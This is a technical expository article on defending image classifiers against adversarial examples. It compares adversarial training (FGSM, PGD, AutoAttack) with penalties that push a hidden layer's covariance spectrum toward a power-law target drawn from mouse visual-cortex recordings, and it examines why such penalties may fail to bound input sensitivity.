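# Training toward target hidden-layer statistics as a substitute for adversarial examples

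## Adversarial examples, hidden-layer statistics and training penalties

A neural network that classifies an image correctly will often misclassify it after someone changes it slightly to cause an error. The changed image is called an adversarial example. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate such images during training and teach the network to classify them correctly.

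Training toward target hidden-layer statistics is an alternative that doesn't generate attacks. It adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as a chosen statistic of the hidden-layer activations moves away from a preset target. The hope is that a network with the right statistics will also be harder to fool. Because the penalty doesn't involve attacks, this hope needs support from theory linking the statistic to the network's sensitivity to input changes, and from tests with real attacks.

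### Adversarial examples and perturbation size

The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007. This corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file after the classifier, GoogLeNet, converts the file to real numbers. GoogLeNet classified the altered copy as a gibbon, though a person sees no difference. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the photograph.

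In general, let x be an input with correct label y. An adversarial example is an input x′ that the network misclassifies and that lies within a distance ε of x:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation size ε means little without a norm, the rule for measuring distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker cannot change any single pixel by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.031 gives a perturbation of size 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm but about 1.7 in the ℓ2 norm.

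Real attackers need not respect either limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of restriction matches real threats poorly. They still defend it, arguing that a network that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unchanged inputs, and robust accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs attacked at a stated ε.

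### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues built their panda example with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network requires a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ does badly on input x. Training computes the gradient of L with respect to the weights and moves the weights to reduce it. FGSM computes the gradient with respect to the input instead, and moves the input to increase the loss:

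$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. It computes the gradient only once.

Their explanation of why so small a change works begins with a single linear unit. The unit computes w·x, and a perturbation δ adds w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the largest addition is εmn, reached when δ = ε sign(w), where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs, so at ε = 0.007 the unit's output can shift by about 1,054 times the size of an average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is ε m √n, or about 2.7 times the size of a weight. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of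 random noise and still have widespread adversarial examples.

FGSM is exact for a linear classifier and an approximation for anything else, since it assumes that the loss keeps rising in the direction in which it rises at x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes the same move in many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

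Here η is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns the input to the permitted region. In the ℓ∞ case, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. If a pixel began at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, a step to 0.54 is clipped to 0.53. The attack usually starts from a random point in the region, and an attacker can repeat it from several such points. For other norms, the step follows the direction of steepest ascent under that norm instead of the sign of the gradient.

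Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation over weights of a maximisation over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs the attack produces. For each batch, the developer runs PGD on every input against the network's current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. A low inner maximum would guarantee that no permitted change produces a high loss. PGD only approximates that maximum, so a low loss under PGD supports this guarantee only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

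The American standards institute NIST (2025) counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proven resilient, along with randomized smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification. The reason to look for a substitute is that adversarial training, as NIST also notes, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and requires extra computation to generate attacks throughout training.

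### The covariance spectrum of a layer

The substitute works on the layers between input and output, the hidden layers. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, set out the quantities that it needs. Layer l takes the vector from the layer below, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b and applies a non-linear function φ to each element:

$$h^{l} = \phi(W^{l}h^{l-1} + b^{l}), \qquad h^{0} = x .$$

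Each element of h is a unit, and its value for a given input is its activation. A hidden-layer statistic is a quantity computed from these activations over many inputs. The mean and the covariance matrix are the basic ones:

$$\mu^{l} = \mathbb{E}[h^{l}], \qquad \Sigma^{l} = \mathbb{E}\big[(h^{l}-\mu^{l})(h^{l}-\mu^{l})^{\top}\big].$$

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how pairs of units vary together. The eigenvalues of Σ, sorted from largest to smallest, are the covariance spectrum. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along one direction, and these directions are perpendicular to one another.

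Suppose that a layer of two units responds to five inputs with the activation vectors (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4). The mean is (3, 3), and subtracting it leaves (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The squared deviations of either unit sum to 10, which over five inputs gives a variance of 2. The products of the two units' deviations sum to 8, which gives a covariance of 1.6. So

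$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.6\\ 1.6 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (2-\lambda)^2 = 1.6^2, \qquad \lambda_1 = 3.6,\quad \lambda_2 = 0.4 .$$

The large eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which both units rise together, and it accounts for 90% of the total variance of 4. The remaining 10% is in the direction in which one unit rises while the other falls. A real layer may have a thousand units and as many eigenvalues, and the important property is then how quickly the eigenvalues decrease from largest to smallest. The layer varies mostly along a few directions if they decrease quickly (a steep spectrum) and equally along all directions if they are all the same (a flat spectrum).

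The covariance does not depend on which input produced which vector. Swapping the activations of the first and last of the five inputs would leave the spectrum at 3.6 and 0.4, but the network would then respond quite differently to those two inputs.

### The penalty and its target

Let S be the chosen statistic and T its target. The method trains the network on

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, R(S, T),$$

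where the penalty R is smallest when S matches T, and the weight β sets how much the penalty counts. (Machine-learning papers usually call R a regulariser.) If the target for the two-unit layer were a flat spectrum of 2 and 2, and R were the sum of squared differences, the penalty would be 1.6² + 1.6² = 5.12, and with β = 0.1 it would add 0.512 to the task loss. Gradient descent then lowers the sum, as it would any other loss: the derivative of R passes back through the eigenvalues and the covariance to the activations, and from there to the weights. Every input in the process is clean. At β = 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger β buys a closer match to the target at some possible expense to the task.

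A target need not be a spectrum.

| Target | Statistic compared with it | A possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A number | One summary of the layer, such as its total variance | Squared difference |
| A sequence | The sorted eigenvalues | Sum of squared gaps, eigenvalue by eigenvalue |
| A distribution | The distribution of activations over many inputs | A measure of divergence between the two distributions |
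| A set of points | The activation vectors of each class | Squared distance from each vector to its class's point |
| A reference matrix | The similarity of the activation vectors for each pair of inputs | Squared difference, entry by entry |

Nassar and colleagues use a sequence of eigenvalues that falls as a power law, a shape taken from recordings of the mouse visual cortex. A single number constrains the network less, because different spectra can match it. For example, (3.6, 0.4) and (2, 2) both have a total variance of 4. A penalty based on a single number, a sequence of eigenvalues or a distribution in its simplest form would not change if two inputs traded activations as described above. A penalty based on a set of class points would change if the two inputs belonged to different classes, because it uses the labels. A reference matrix requires the most data because it is tied to particular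 inputs. It might require, for example, recordings from an animal's neurons while the animal looks at the same images that the network receives.

### Weight penalties, gradient penalties and normalisation layers

Several older techniques are easy to confuse with this one, and one of them shares its name. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, penalise the largest singular value of each hidden layer's weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This value belongs to the spectrum of the weights and can be computed from them alone, whereas the covariance spectrum also depends on the non-linear function and the data.

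Goodfellow and colleagues worked out how a penalty on weights differs from adversarial training for a linear classifier with two classes. The loss there depends on the margin, the amount by which the score favours the right class. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss, so the term has less influence as the margins grow. Weight decay instead adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, and this penalty continues to shrink the weights even when the margins are large. A penalty on a hidden-layer statistic is also added to the loss, but it stops affecting the weights when the statistic reaches its target, whatever the margins are.

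Penalties on input gradients address adversarial vulnerability more directly. They act on the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's activations (or of the network's outputs) with respect to the input, which measures how much the network responds to a very small change in a single input. The covariance, by contrast, compares responses to different inputs, which may be far apart. Yang and colleagues prove that the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example is at least a certain quantity divided by the largest Jacobian norm in the neighbourhood. Their penalty on weights is an easily computed substitute for that norm, because the norm is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values if the slope of the non-linear function never exceeds 1.

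Normalisation layers set the statistics of activations by construction. Batch normalisation rescales each unit to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of inputs, then applies a learned rescaling. Before that second step, the two-unit layer still has a correlation of 0.8 between its units and a spectrum of 1.8 and 0.2. Whitening also removes the correlations. Nassar and colleagues whiten by subtracting the mean and multiplying by the inverse of a matrix R for which RRᵀ = Σ, which makes the spectrum exactly 1 and 1. Neither operation has a β, and the network cannot give up some of the match for a better task loss, as it can under a penalty.

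### Gradient masking, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where this one failed. The limit can be far too high when the attack relies on misleading gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say that a defence causes gradient masking if it lacks useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. The examples still exist, but the attack cannot find them.

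Masking can arise simply from the scale of a network's scores. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks toward zero as the network's confidence in the right class approaches 1. With two classes, if the right one scores 5 higher, the network gives the wrong one a probability of about 0.007, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying all scores by 100 reduces that probability to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in single precision. The computed gradient is then zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The rescaled network still makes the same decision on every input, so it has the same adversarial examples. A penalty on hidden activations could unintentionally have a similar effect, for instance by pushing units into the flat part of their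 non-linear function.

Passing FGSM alone is weak evidence that a defence works. FGSM takes one gradient, at the clean input, and tries one point, a corner of the permitted box. If that gradient is masked, or the loss curves inside the box, that point may be harmless even though others nearby are not. Carlini and colleagues note that FGSM's inventors never meant it as a strong test and that many defences stop it almost perfectly, and they advise against using it as the only attack in an evaluation. However, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes it as the most widely used evaluation method in the literature.

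Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks that cannot see the network's internals do better than attacks that can.
- Attacks with no limit on ε still fail on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

A defence can show none of the five signs even when masking is the main source of its apparent robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed such a defence in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

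Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to address weak testing. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other divides the gap between the scores of the right class and a rival by a further difference of scores, so multiplying every score by 100 does not change the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence.

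A fixed set of attacks can only be a minimum test, because it isn't tailored to the defence being tested. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who knows how it works and is limited only by the stated threat model (the agreed ε, norm and access). In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue that this step can't be automated, since each defence needs its own loss function and tuning. One technique they describe looks well suited to defences that shape hidden layers. The attacker picks a natural input from another class, then searches within ε of the original input for a perturbed version whose activations at some inner layer match those of the input from the other class.

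## A power-law target for a layer's covariance spectrum

The power-law target comes from an experiment on mice, reported in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer et al., 2019). The researchers showed awake mice large sets of images, including a set of 2,800 photographs from ImageNet, and recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each photograph produced a vector of about 10,000 responses, so the researchers could compute a covariance spectrum for the neurons as they would for the units of a hidden layer.

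The nth eigenvalue turned out to be roughly proportional to 1/n. The tenth direction carried about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth. In the general form

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha},$$

this is a power law with exponent α ≈ 1. On a graph with two logarithmic axes it appears as a straight line of slope −α, so papers often call α the slope. Photographs have a power-law spectrum of their own, which the neurons might simply have passed on. To rule this out, Stringer and colleagues also showed the mice whitened images, and the 1/n pattern persisted.

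They interpret the pattern as a compromise between information and robustness. A population of neurons carries the most information when its responses are uncorrelated, which makes the spectrum flat, but it is most robust when many neurons share the same signal, which makes the spectrum steep. Using a theorem, they argue that 1/n is about as flat as a spectrum can be before tiny changes in the image start to dominate the response.

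### The 1 + 2/d theorem

Suppose that the inputs lie on a manifold of dimension d, meaning that d numbers are enough to specify an input's position among its neighbours. Striped patterns that differ only in their angle have d = 1, for example. Let f be the code, the function that turns an input into a vector of responses, and let the number of neurons go to infinity. Stringer and colleagues proved two conditions:

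- If f is continuous, its eigenvalues must fall faster than n⁻¹.
- If f is also differentiable, they must fall faster than n to the power −(1 + 2/d).

The first condition follows from the total variance being finite. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) explains that the eigenvalues of a continuous code sum to this variance (scaled by the number of neurons). With an exponent of 1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand terms and 14.4 after a million. With an exponent of 1.2, the sum never exceeds 5.6.

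We can roughly derive the 2/d by supposing that the code consists of waves across the manifold, with finer waves carrying less variance. Differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its amplitude by k and its variance by k². In d dimensions there are about kᵈ waves with frequency up to k, so the nth wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d), and differentiating it multiplies its variance by about n^(2/d). The derivative has finite variance only if the sum of n^(2/d) λₙ is finite, which for a power law requires an exponent greater than 1 + 2/d.

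The bound is therefore 3 for inputs that vary along one dimension, 1.2 for ten dimensions and 1.02 for a hundred. Natural images vary along many dimensions, so their bound should be close to 1. The theorem also predicts steeper spectra for simpler sets of images, and Stringer and colleagues confirmed this in the mice. The Pachitariu and Stringer laboratory's plain-language account reports a measured exponent of 1.04 for natural images. It describes continuity and smoothness as the minimal protections a brain needs against adversarial examples.

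The theorem is of limited use for defending against adversarial examples because it shows that a steep enough spectrum is necessary for a smooth code, not that it is sufficient. Suppose every neuron is silent when an image's average brightness is below some threshold and fires at a fixed rate above it. All the neurons then rise and fall together, so the covariance has a single non-zero eigenvalue, which is the steepest spectrum possible. Yet an arbitrarily small change in brightness at the threshold switches the whole population on or off.

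The theorem also assumes infinitely many neurons. Ghosh and colleagues point out that in a finite layer the eigenvalues have a finite sum for any α ≥ 0, so α need not reveal anything about the geometry of the code. A finite network of sigmoid units (units with a smooth, S-shaped response) is differentiable for any weights, even if its spectrum is perfectly flat. What matters for such a network is how strongly its output responds to small changes in its input, which the theorem does not quantify. Nassar and colleagues answer that sufficiently wide networks have been observed to behave much like infinitely wide ones, which is a reasonable motive for an experiment but not a guarantee.

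They also note that the theorem treats everything between the image and the recorded responses as a single function. A deep network is a chain of functions, and the theorem does not establish what spectrum its intermediate layers should have.

### Re-analyses of the mouse recordings

The exponent of 1 depends on how one separates signal from noise. A neuron responds differently each time the same photograph appears, and this variation adds to the covariance. Stringer and colleagues showed each photograph twice and used a method they called cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA). The method finds the directions along which the responses vary most, noise included, and uses the two showings to estimate how much of the variance along each direction is signal.

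Pospisil and Pillow (2024) argue in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that this estimate is biased, because noise can tilt the estimated directions. Suppose the signal has variance 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and noise rotates the estimated directions by 30 degrees. The measured signal variances are then 4 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 3.25 and 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.75. The spectrum therefore looks flatter than it is, and the estimated exponent is too low.

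They tested this on simulated recordings that matched the real ones but had a known exponent. cvPCA underestimated the exponent throughout, and by more when the signal and noise directions were unrelated. Their own method estimates the average of the eigenvalues, of their squares and of higher powers, then looks for a spectrum with those averages. It can estimate the averages without bias even from few images, and it doesn't need to estimate directions. In the same simulations, it recovered the correct exponent.

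The new method gave a broken power law for the seven original recordings, with one exponent for roughly the first ten eigenvalues and another for the rest.

| | cvPCA | Pospisil and Pillow's method |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, first ~10 eigenvalues | Left out of the fit | About 0.5 |
| Exponent, later eigenvalues | 1.01 on average | 1.20 on average |

The first ten directions held about 30% of the signal variance. Under the broken power law, 357 directions captured 75% of the variance, whereas a spectrum with exponent 1 would have needed 902. The peer-reviewed version of the paper (2025) still reports the broken power law and the faster decay of the later eigenvalues.

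If the re-analysis is right, the mouse spectrum doesn't have an exponent of 1 anywhere. This is consistent with the theorem, since a tail exponent of 1.2 is compatible with a differentiable code whenever d is greater than 10. But the mouse cortex would no longer be at the limit that smoothness allows, and the apparent match between that limit and the data had made α = 1 so attractive as a target. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise in the image and in the neurons might explain the spectrum without any smoothness constraint.

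Other work supports parts of the original picture. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques. However, it used only 166 neurons and estimated the exponent with cvPCA, so any bias in that method would affect its result too. A conference abstract, *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, used yet another estimator and reports a power law across more than 1,000 dimensions in both mice and humans, which is harder to reconcile with a break near the tenth eigenvalue. For the exponent in these particular recordings, Pospisil and Pillow have the stronger case, because they checked both methods against data with a known answer.

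Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, accept the 1/n spectrum but reject the usual explanation for it. They prove that a large population can represent its input well even when its responses are not smooth, and they derive the spectrum from a trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely an ideal observer could recover the input from noisy responses. Adversarial robustness requires a classifier to keep its answer when an attacker chooses the change to the input, so their proof doesn't show that unsmooth networks resist such attacks. It still weakens the inference that brains have a 1/n spectrum because they need it for robustness.

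### The penalty of Nassar and colleagues

Nassar and colleagues turned the original finding into a training penalty before these re-analyses appeared. For a layer l with N units and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N, the penalty, with its weight β included, is

$$R_l = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=\tau}^{N}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)^2+\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)\right], \qquad \gamma_n=\kappa\, n^{-\alpha}.$$

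Here γₙ is the target for the nth eigenvalue. The penalty begins at the cut-off index τ, which is set to 10 because the mouse spectrum followed a power law only from about the tenth eigenvalue onwards. The constant κ = λ_τ τ^α makes the target equal the actual spectrum at the cut-off, so γ_τ = λ_τ. The first nine eigenvalues can take any values that keep the list in order.

Inside the sum, the squared term grows as the ratio of eigenvalue to target moves away from 1 in either direction. The second term is zero unless the eigenvalue is above its target. Nassar and colleagues added this extra penalty because, under the theorem, eigenvalues that decay too slowly imply a discontinuous code or unbounded gradients in an infinitely wide layer.

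Suppose that the tenth eigenvalue is 0.5 and α = 1. Then κ = 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the target for the twentieth eigenvalue is 5/20 = 0.25. The contribution of the twentieth eigenvalue, before multiplying by β/N, depends on its actual value:

| Eigenvalue at n = 20 | Ratio to target | Squared term | Extra term | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
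| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The values 0.40 and 0.10 are equally far from the target, but the larger one costs more than twice as much.

Because the penalty uses ratios instead of differences, the same relative error counts equally for small and large eigenvalues. The target at n = 500 is 0.01, so an eigenvalue of 0.016 has the same ratio of 1.6 as the one at n = 20 and contributes the same 0.96. A penalty on squared differences would give 0.15² = 0.0225 at n = 20 but only 0.006² = 0.000036 at n = 500, so the tail would have almost no effect. The tail matters because the theorem concerns only how the spectrum behaves as n grows.

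Over a whole layer, the penalty for slow decay can be far larger than the penalty for fast decay. In a layer of 1,000 units, if every eigenvalue from the tenth onwards is equal, the ratio of the nth eigenvalue to its target is n/10. This ratio reaches 100 at the last eigenvalue, and the total penalty is about 3,300β. If every eigenvalue after the tenth is zero instead, each adds β/1,000, and the total is only 0.99β. The penalty therefore discourages a flat tail much more strongly than it discourages a layer from using only ten directions.

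Because the target starts from the layer's own tenth eigenvalue, the penalty constrains the shape of the spectrum but not its size. Multiplying all the activations by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue and every target by 100, which leaves the penalty unchanged but makes the layer's response to any small change in the input ten times larger. The spectrum can also match the target without any change in its tail if the tenth eigenvalue rises. In the example above, if the tenth eigenvalue rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the target at n = 20 rises to 0.40, and an eigenvalue of 0.40 there is no longer penalized.

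Nassar and colleagues trained their networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They did not know d, the dimension of the manifold on which the digits lie, so in choosing α = 1 they also assumed that d is large enough for 1 + 2/d to be close to 1. If digits varied along only ten dimensions, the bound would be 1.2, and the theorem would rule out a spectrum with α = 1 for a differentiable code of infinite width.

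The re-analysis of the mouse data creates a similar mismatch. The cut-off at 10 happens to exclude most of the shallow part of the spectrum that Pospisil and Pillow found, but the tail they found is steeper than the target. With an exponent of 1.2, the eigenvalue at n = 1,000 would be about 40% of the value that α = 1 prescribes, and its term in the penalty would be 0.36. A layer that reproduced the re-analysed mouse spectrum exactly would therefore be penalised. Setting α to 1.2 would fix this, since the formula works for any exponent.

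### A penalty on the fitted slope

Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, wanted to know whether exponents other than 1 might work better, and they used a simpler penalty. They take the logarithms of the eigenvalues and of their indices, fit a straight line by least squares over a chosen range of indices, and read off its slope:

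$$\hat\alpha = -\,\frac{\sum_n (\log n-\overline{\log n})(\log\lambda_n-\overline{\log\lambda})}{\sum_n(\log n-\overline{\log n})^2}, \qquad R=\beta\,|\hat\alpha-\alpha_{\text{target}}| .$$

The bars denote averages over the range. If the fitted exponent is 1.4, the target is 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.04. A fitted exponent of 0.6 gives the same value, because this penalty has no extra term for slow decay. Like the penalty of Nassar and colleagues, it doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations, because scaling them shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

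A fitted slope can hide a bend in the spectrum. Consider just four eigenvalues, at indices that double each time so that they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis:

| Index n | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with α = 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Bent spectrum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The bent spectrum is flat from 10 to 20, then has an exponent of 1 from 20 to 40 and 2 from 40 to 80. A least-squares line through its four points has a slope of exactly −1, so with a target of 1 the penalty of Gerum and colleagues is zero. The eigenvalue-by-eigenvalue penalty is (2 − 1)² + (2 − 1) = 2 at each of the two middle points, for a total of 4 before multiplying by β/N.

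Pospisil and Pillow used their own method to fit a single power law to one mouse recording and got an exponent of 0.90. That value matched neither part of the spectrum, which was better described by exponents near 0.5 in its shallow part and near 1.2 in its tail.

Gerum and colleagues choose the range of indices to cover the part of the spectrum that looks straight, and the penalty excludes eigenvalues outside it. Within the range, later eigenvalues dominate the fit because they are more crowded on a logarithmic axis. Between indices 10 and 1,000, for example, half the eigenvalues lie above index 505, in the last 15% of the axis. A short bend near the beginning will therefore hardly affect the fitted slope.

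In return, the simpler penalty gives experimenters a single setting to vary, the target exponent. Gerum and colleagues tried a range of values, and in several of their networks exponents of about 2 to 3 gave more robustness than an exponent of 1. They tentatively suggest that a brain benefits from using many directions because it has to serve many tasks, while a network trained to classify one kind of image may need only a few.

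Support for α = 1 in artificial networks also came from networks trained without a spectral penalty. Ghosh and colleagues found that, across several architectures and training methods, networks whose exponent was closer to 1 tended to perform better on new tasks. They connect this to a result by Bartlett and colleagues on linear regression, where a model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well if the eigenvalues fall as 1/n with a small logarithmic correction. Both findings concern accuracy on ordinary inputs, not resistance to attack. Gerum and colleagues also observe that networks that learn a task well may end up near α = 1 without the exponent causing their good performance, in which case imposing that exponent on a network would not necessarily improve it.

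## Hidden-layer variance and sensitivity to small input changes

The argument that a well-shaped spectrum makes a network robust has four steps:

1. The penalty gives a hidden layer a spectrum that falls quickly enough.
2. A layer with such a spectrum is smooth.
3. The activations of a smooth layer barely move when an attacker makes a small change to the input.
4. If the activations barely move, the network keeps its answer.

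Even if the penalty shapes the spectrum as intended, it doesn't guarantee smoothness, because Stringer and colleagues proved only that smoothness implies a steep spectrum, not the converse. Smoothness also wouldn't prevent small input changes from causing large changes in the activations. For example, the function 1,000x is differentiable everywhere but multiplies every change in its input by 1,000.

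### Two networks with the same spectrum

Covariance measures how a layer's activations vary across the data, whereas an attack exploits how they vary around one input. The attacker can also move that input in directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose that the inputs have three independent coordinates with variances 1, 0.09 and 0.0001, and compare two linear networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
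|---|---|---|
| Outputs | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, 30x₃) |
| Variance of first output | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of second output | 0.09 | 30² × 0.0001 = 0.09 |
| Largest response to an input change of length 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

Both networks have the spectrum (1, 0.09), yet B is 30 times as sensitive as A in its worst direction. A penalty on the covariance has the same value for both, whatever its target. If the coordinates are normally distributed, the outputs of A and B even have the same joint distribution, so a penalty that compares whole distributions also has the same value for both.

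For any linear layer h = Jx, the covariance of the activations is JΣₓJᵀ, where Σₓ is the covariance of the inputs. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, this reduces to JJᵀ, and its spectrum determines exactly how much the layer stretches changes in its input. Otherwise the spectrum only gives an upper bound on the stretch of √(λ₁/v), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the activation covariance and v is the smallest variance of the inputs in any direction. In the example this bound is √(1/0.0001) = 100, which is too loose to rule out B.

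For real images there may be no limit. In MNIST the corner pixels are black in every image, so v is zero. If a fully connected network receives black as 0, its weights on those pixels multiply zero throughout training, so no loss computed from clean activations can change them. Without weight decay they keep their random starting values, which affect the hidden layer if an attacker turns the corner pixels grey.

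Training may well produce networks like A. If a unit starts with equal weights on x₂ and x₃, the derivative of its variance is 900 times larger with respect to the weight on x₂ than the weight on x₃, so a penalty for too little variance will mostly raise the weight on x₂. But a power-law target requires variance along hundreds of uncorrelated directions. Once a linear layer has used the directions in which its inputs vary most, it can add variance only by amplifying those in which they vary least, which makes it more sensitive. The penalty of Nassar and colleagues reduces this pressure but does not eliminate it, because it penalizes an eigenvalue less for being below its target than for being above it.

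### The input Jacobian and the distance to an adversarial example

A and B differ in their input Jacobians. For a layer with activations h, the entries of this matrix are

$$J_{ki}(x) = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

so a small change δ in the input moves the activations by about Jδ. The largest singular value of J, written ‖J‖₂, is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a change. It is 1 for A and 30 for B. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than ‖J‖₂ and is easier to compute.

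Yang and colleagues use the Jacobian to bound the distance Δₓ from an input x to its nearest adversarial example in the ℓ2 norm. Let h be the last hidden layer, and let w_c and w_k be the weights with which the output layer scores the right class c and the wrong class k that the attack produces. Then

$$\Delta_x \;\ge\; \frac{m(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_2\le R}\|J(y)\|_2}, \qquad m(x)=\frac{(w_c-w_k)\cdot h(x)}{\|w_c-w_k\|_2}.$$

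Here R is a radius large enough to contain the adversarial example, and m(x) is the distance from the activation vector to the boundary between the two classes. The proof assumes a continuously differentiable network with a linear output layer. An attacker must move the activations by at least m(x) to change the predicted class. Moving the input by a distance Δ moves the activations by at most Δ times the largest Jacobian norm along the path, so Δ must be at least m(x) divided by that norm.

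Suppose A and B each choose between two classes by the sign of their second output. The input (0, 0.3, 0.01) produces the activations (0, 0.3) in both networks, so m = 0.3 in both. The bound is 0.3/1 = 0.3 for A and 0.3/30 = 0.01 for B. These bounds equal the true distances to the boundary, since the input reaches it when x₂ moves to zero in A or x₃ moves to zero in B.

Because m(x) appears in the bound, keeping the movements of the activations small protects the answer only if they are small compared with the distance to the boundary. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies both the Jacobian and m(x) by 10 and leaves the bound unchanged. A spectral penalty that ignores the overall scale of the activations therefore loses nothing by doing so, but it does not measure the ratio of the Jacobian to m(x).

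A network can't reduce its Jacobian to zero, because its output would then stop responding to the input. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) makes this argument for classifiers whose scores near an input x have the form Jx + b. Weight decay limits b, so for the correct class to outscore the others by a fixed margin, Jx has to supply most of that margin. The paper also shows that classifiers with zero Jacobians perform worse.

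### Input gradients and adversarial training

Adversarial training also penalises input derivatives, at least for small perturbations. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i .$$

If the attacker can change each input by at most ε, the sum is largest at the FGSM step, δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ), so the loss under attack is about

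$$L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i| .$$

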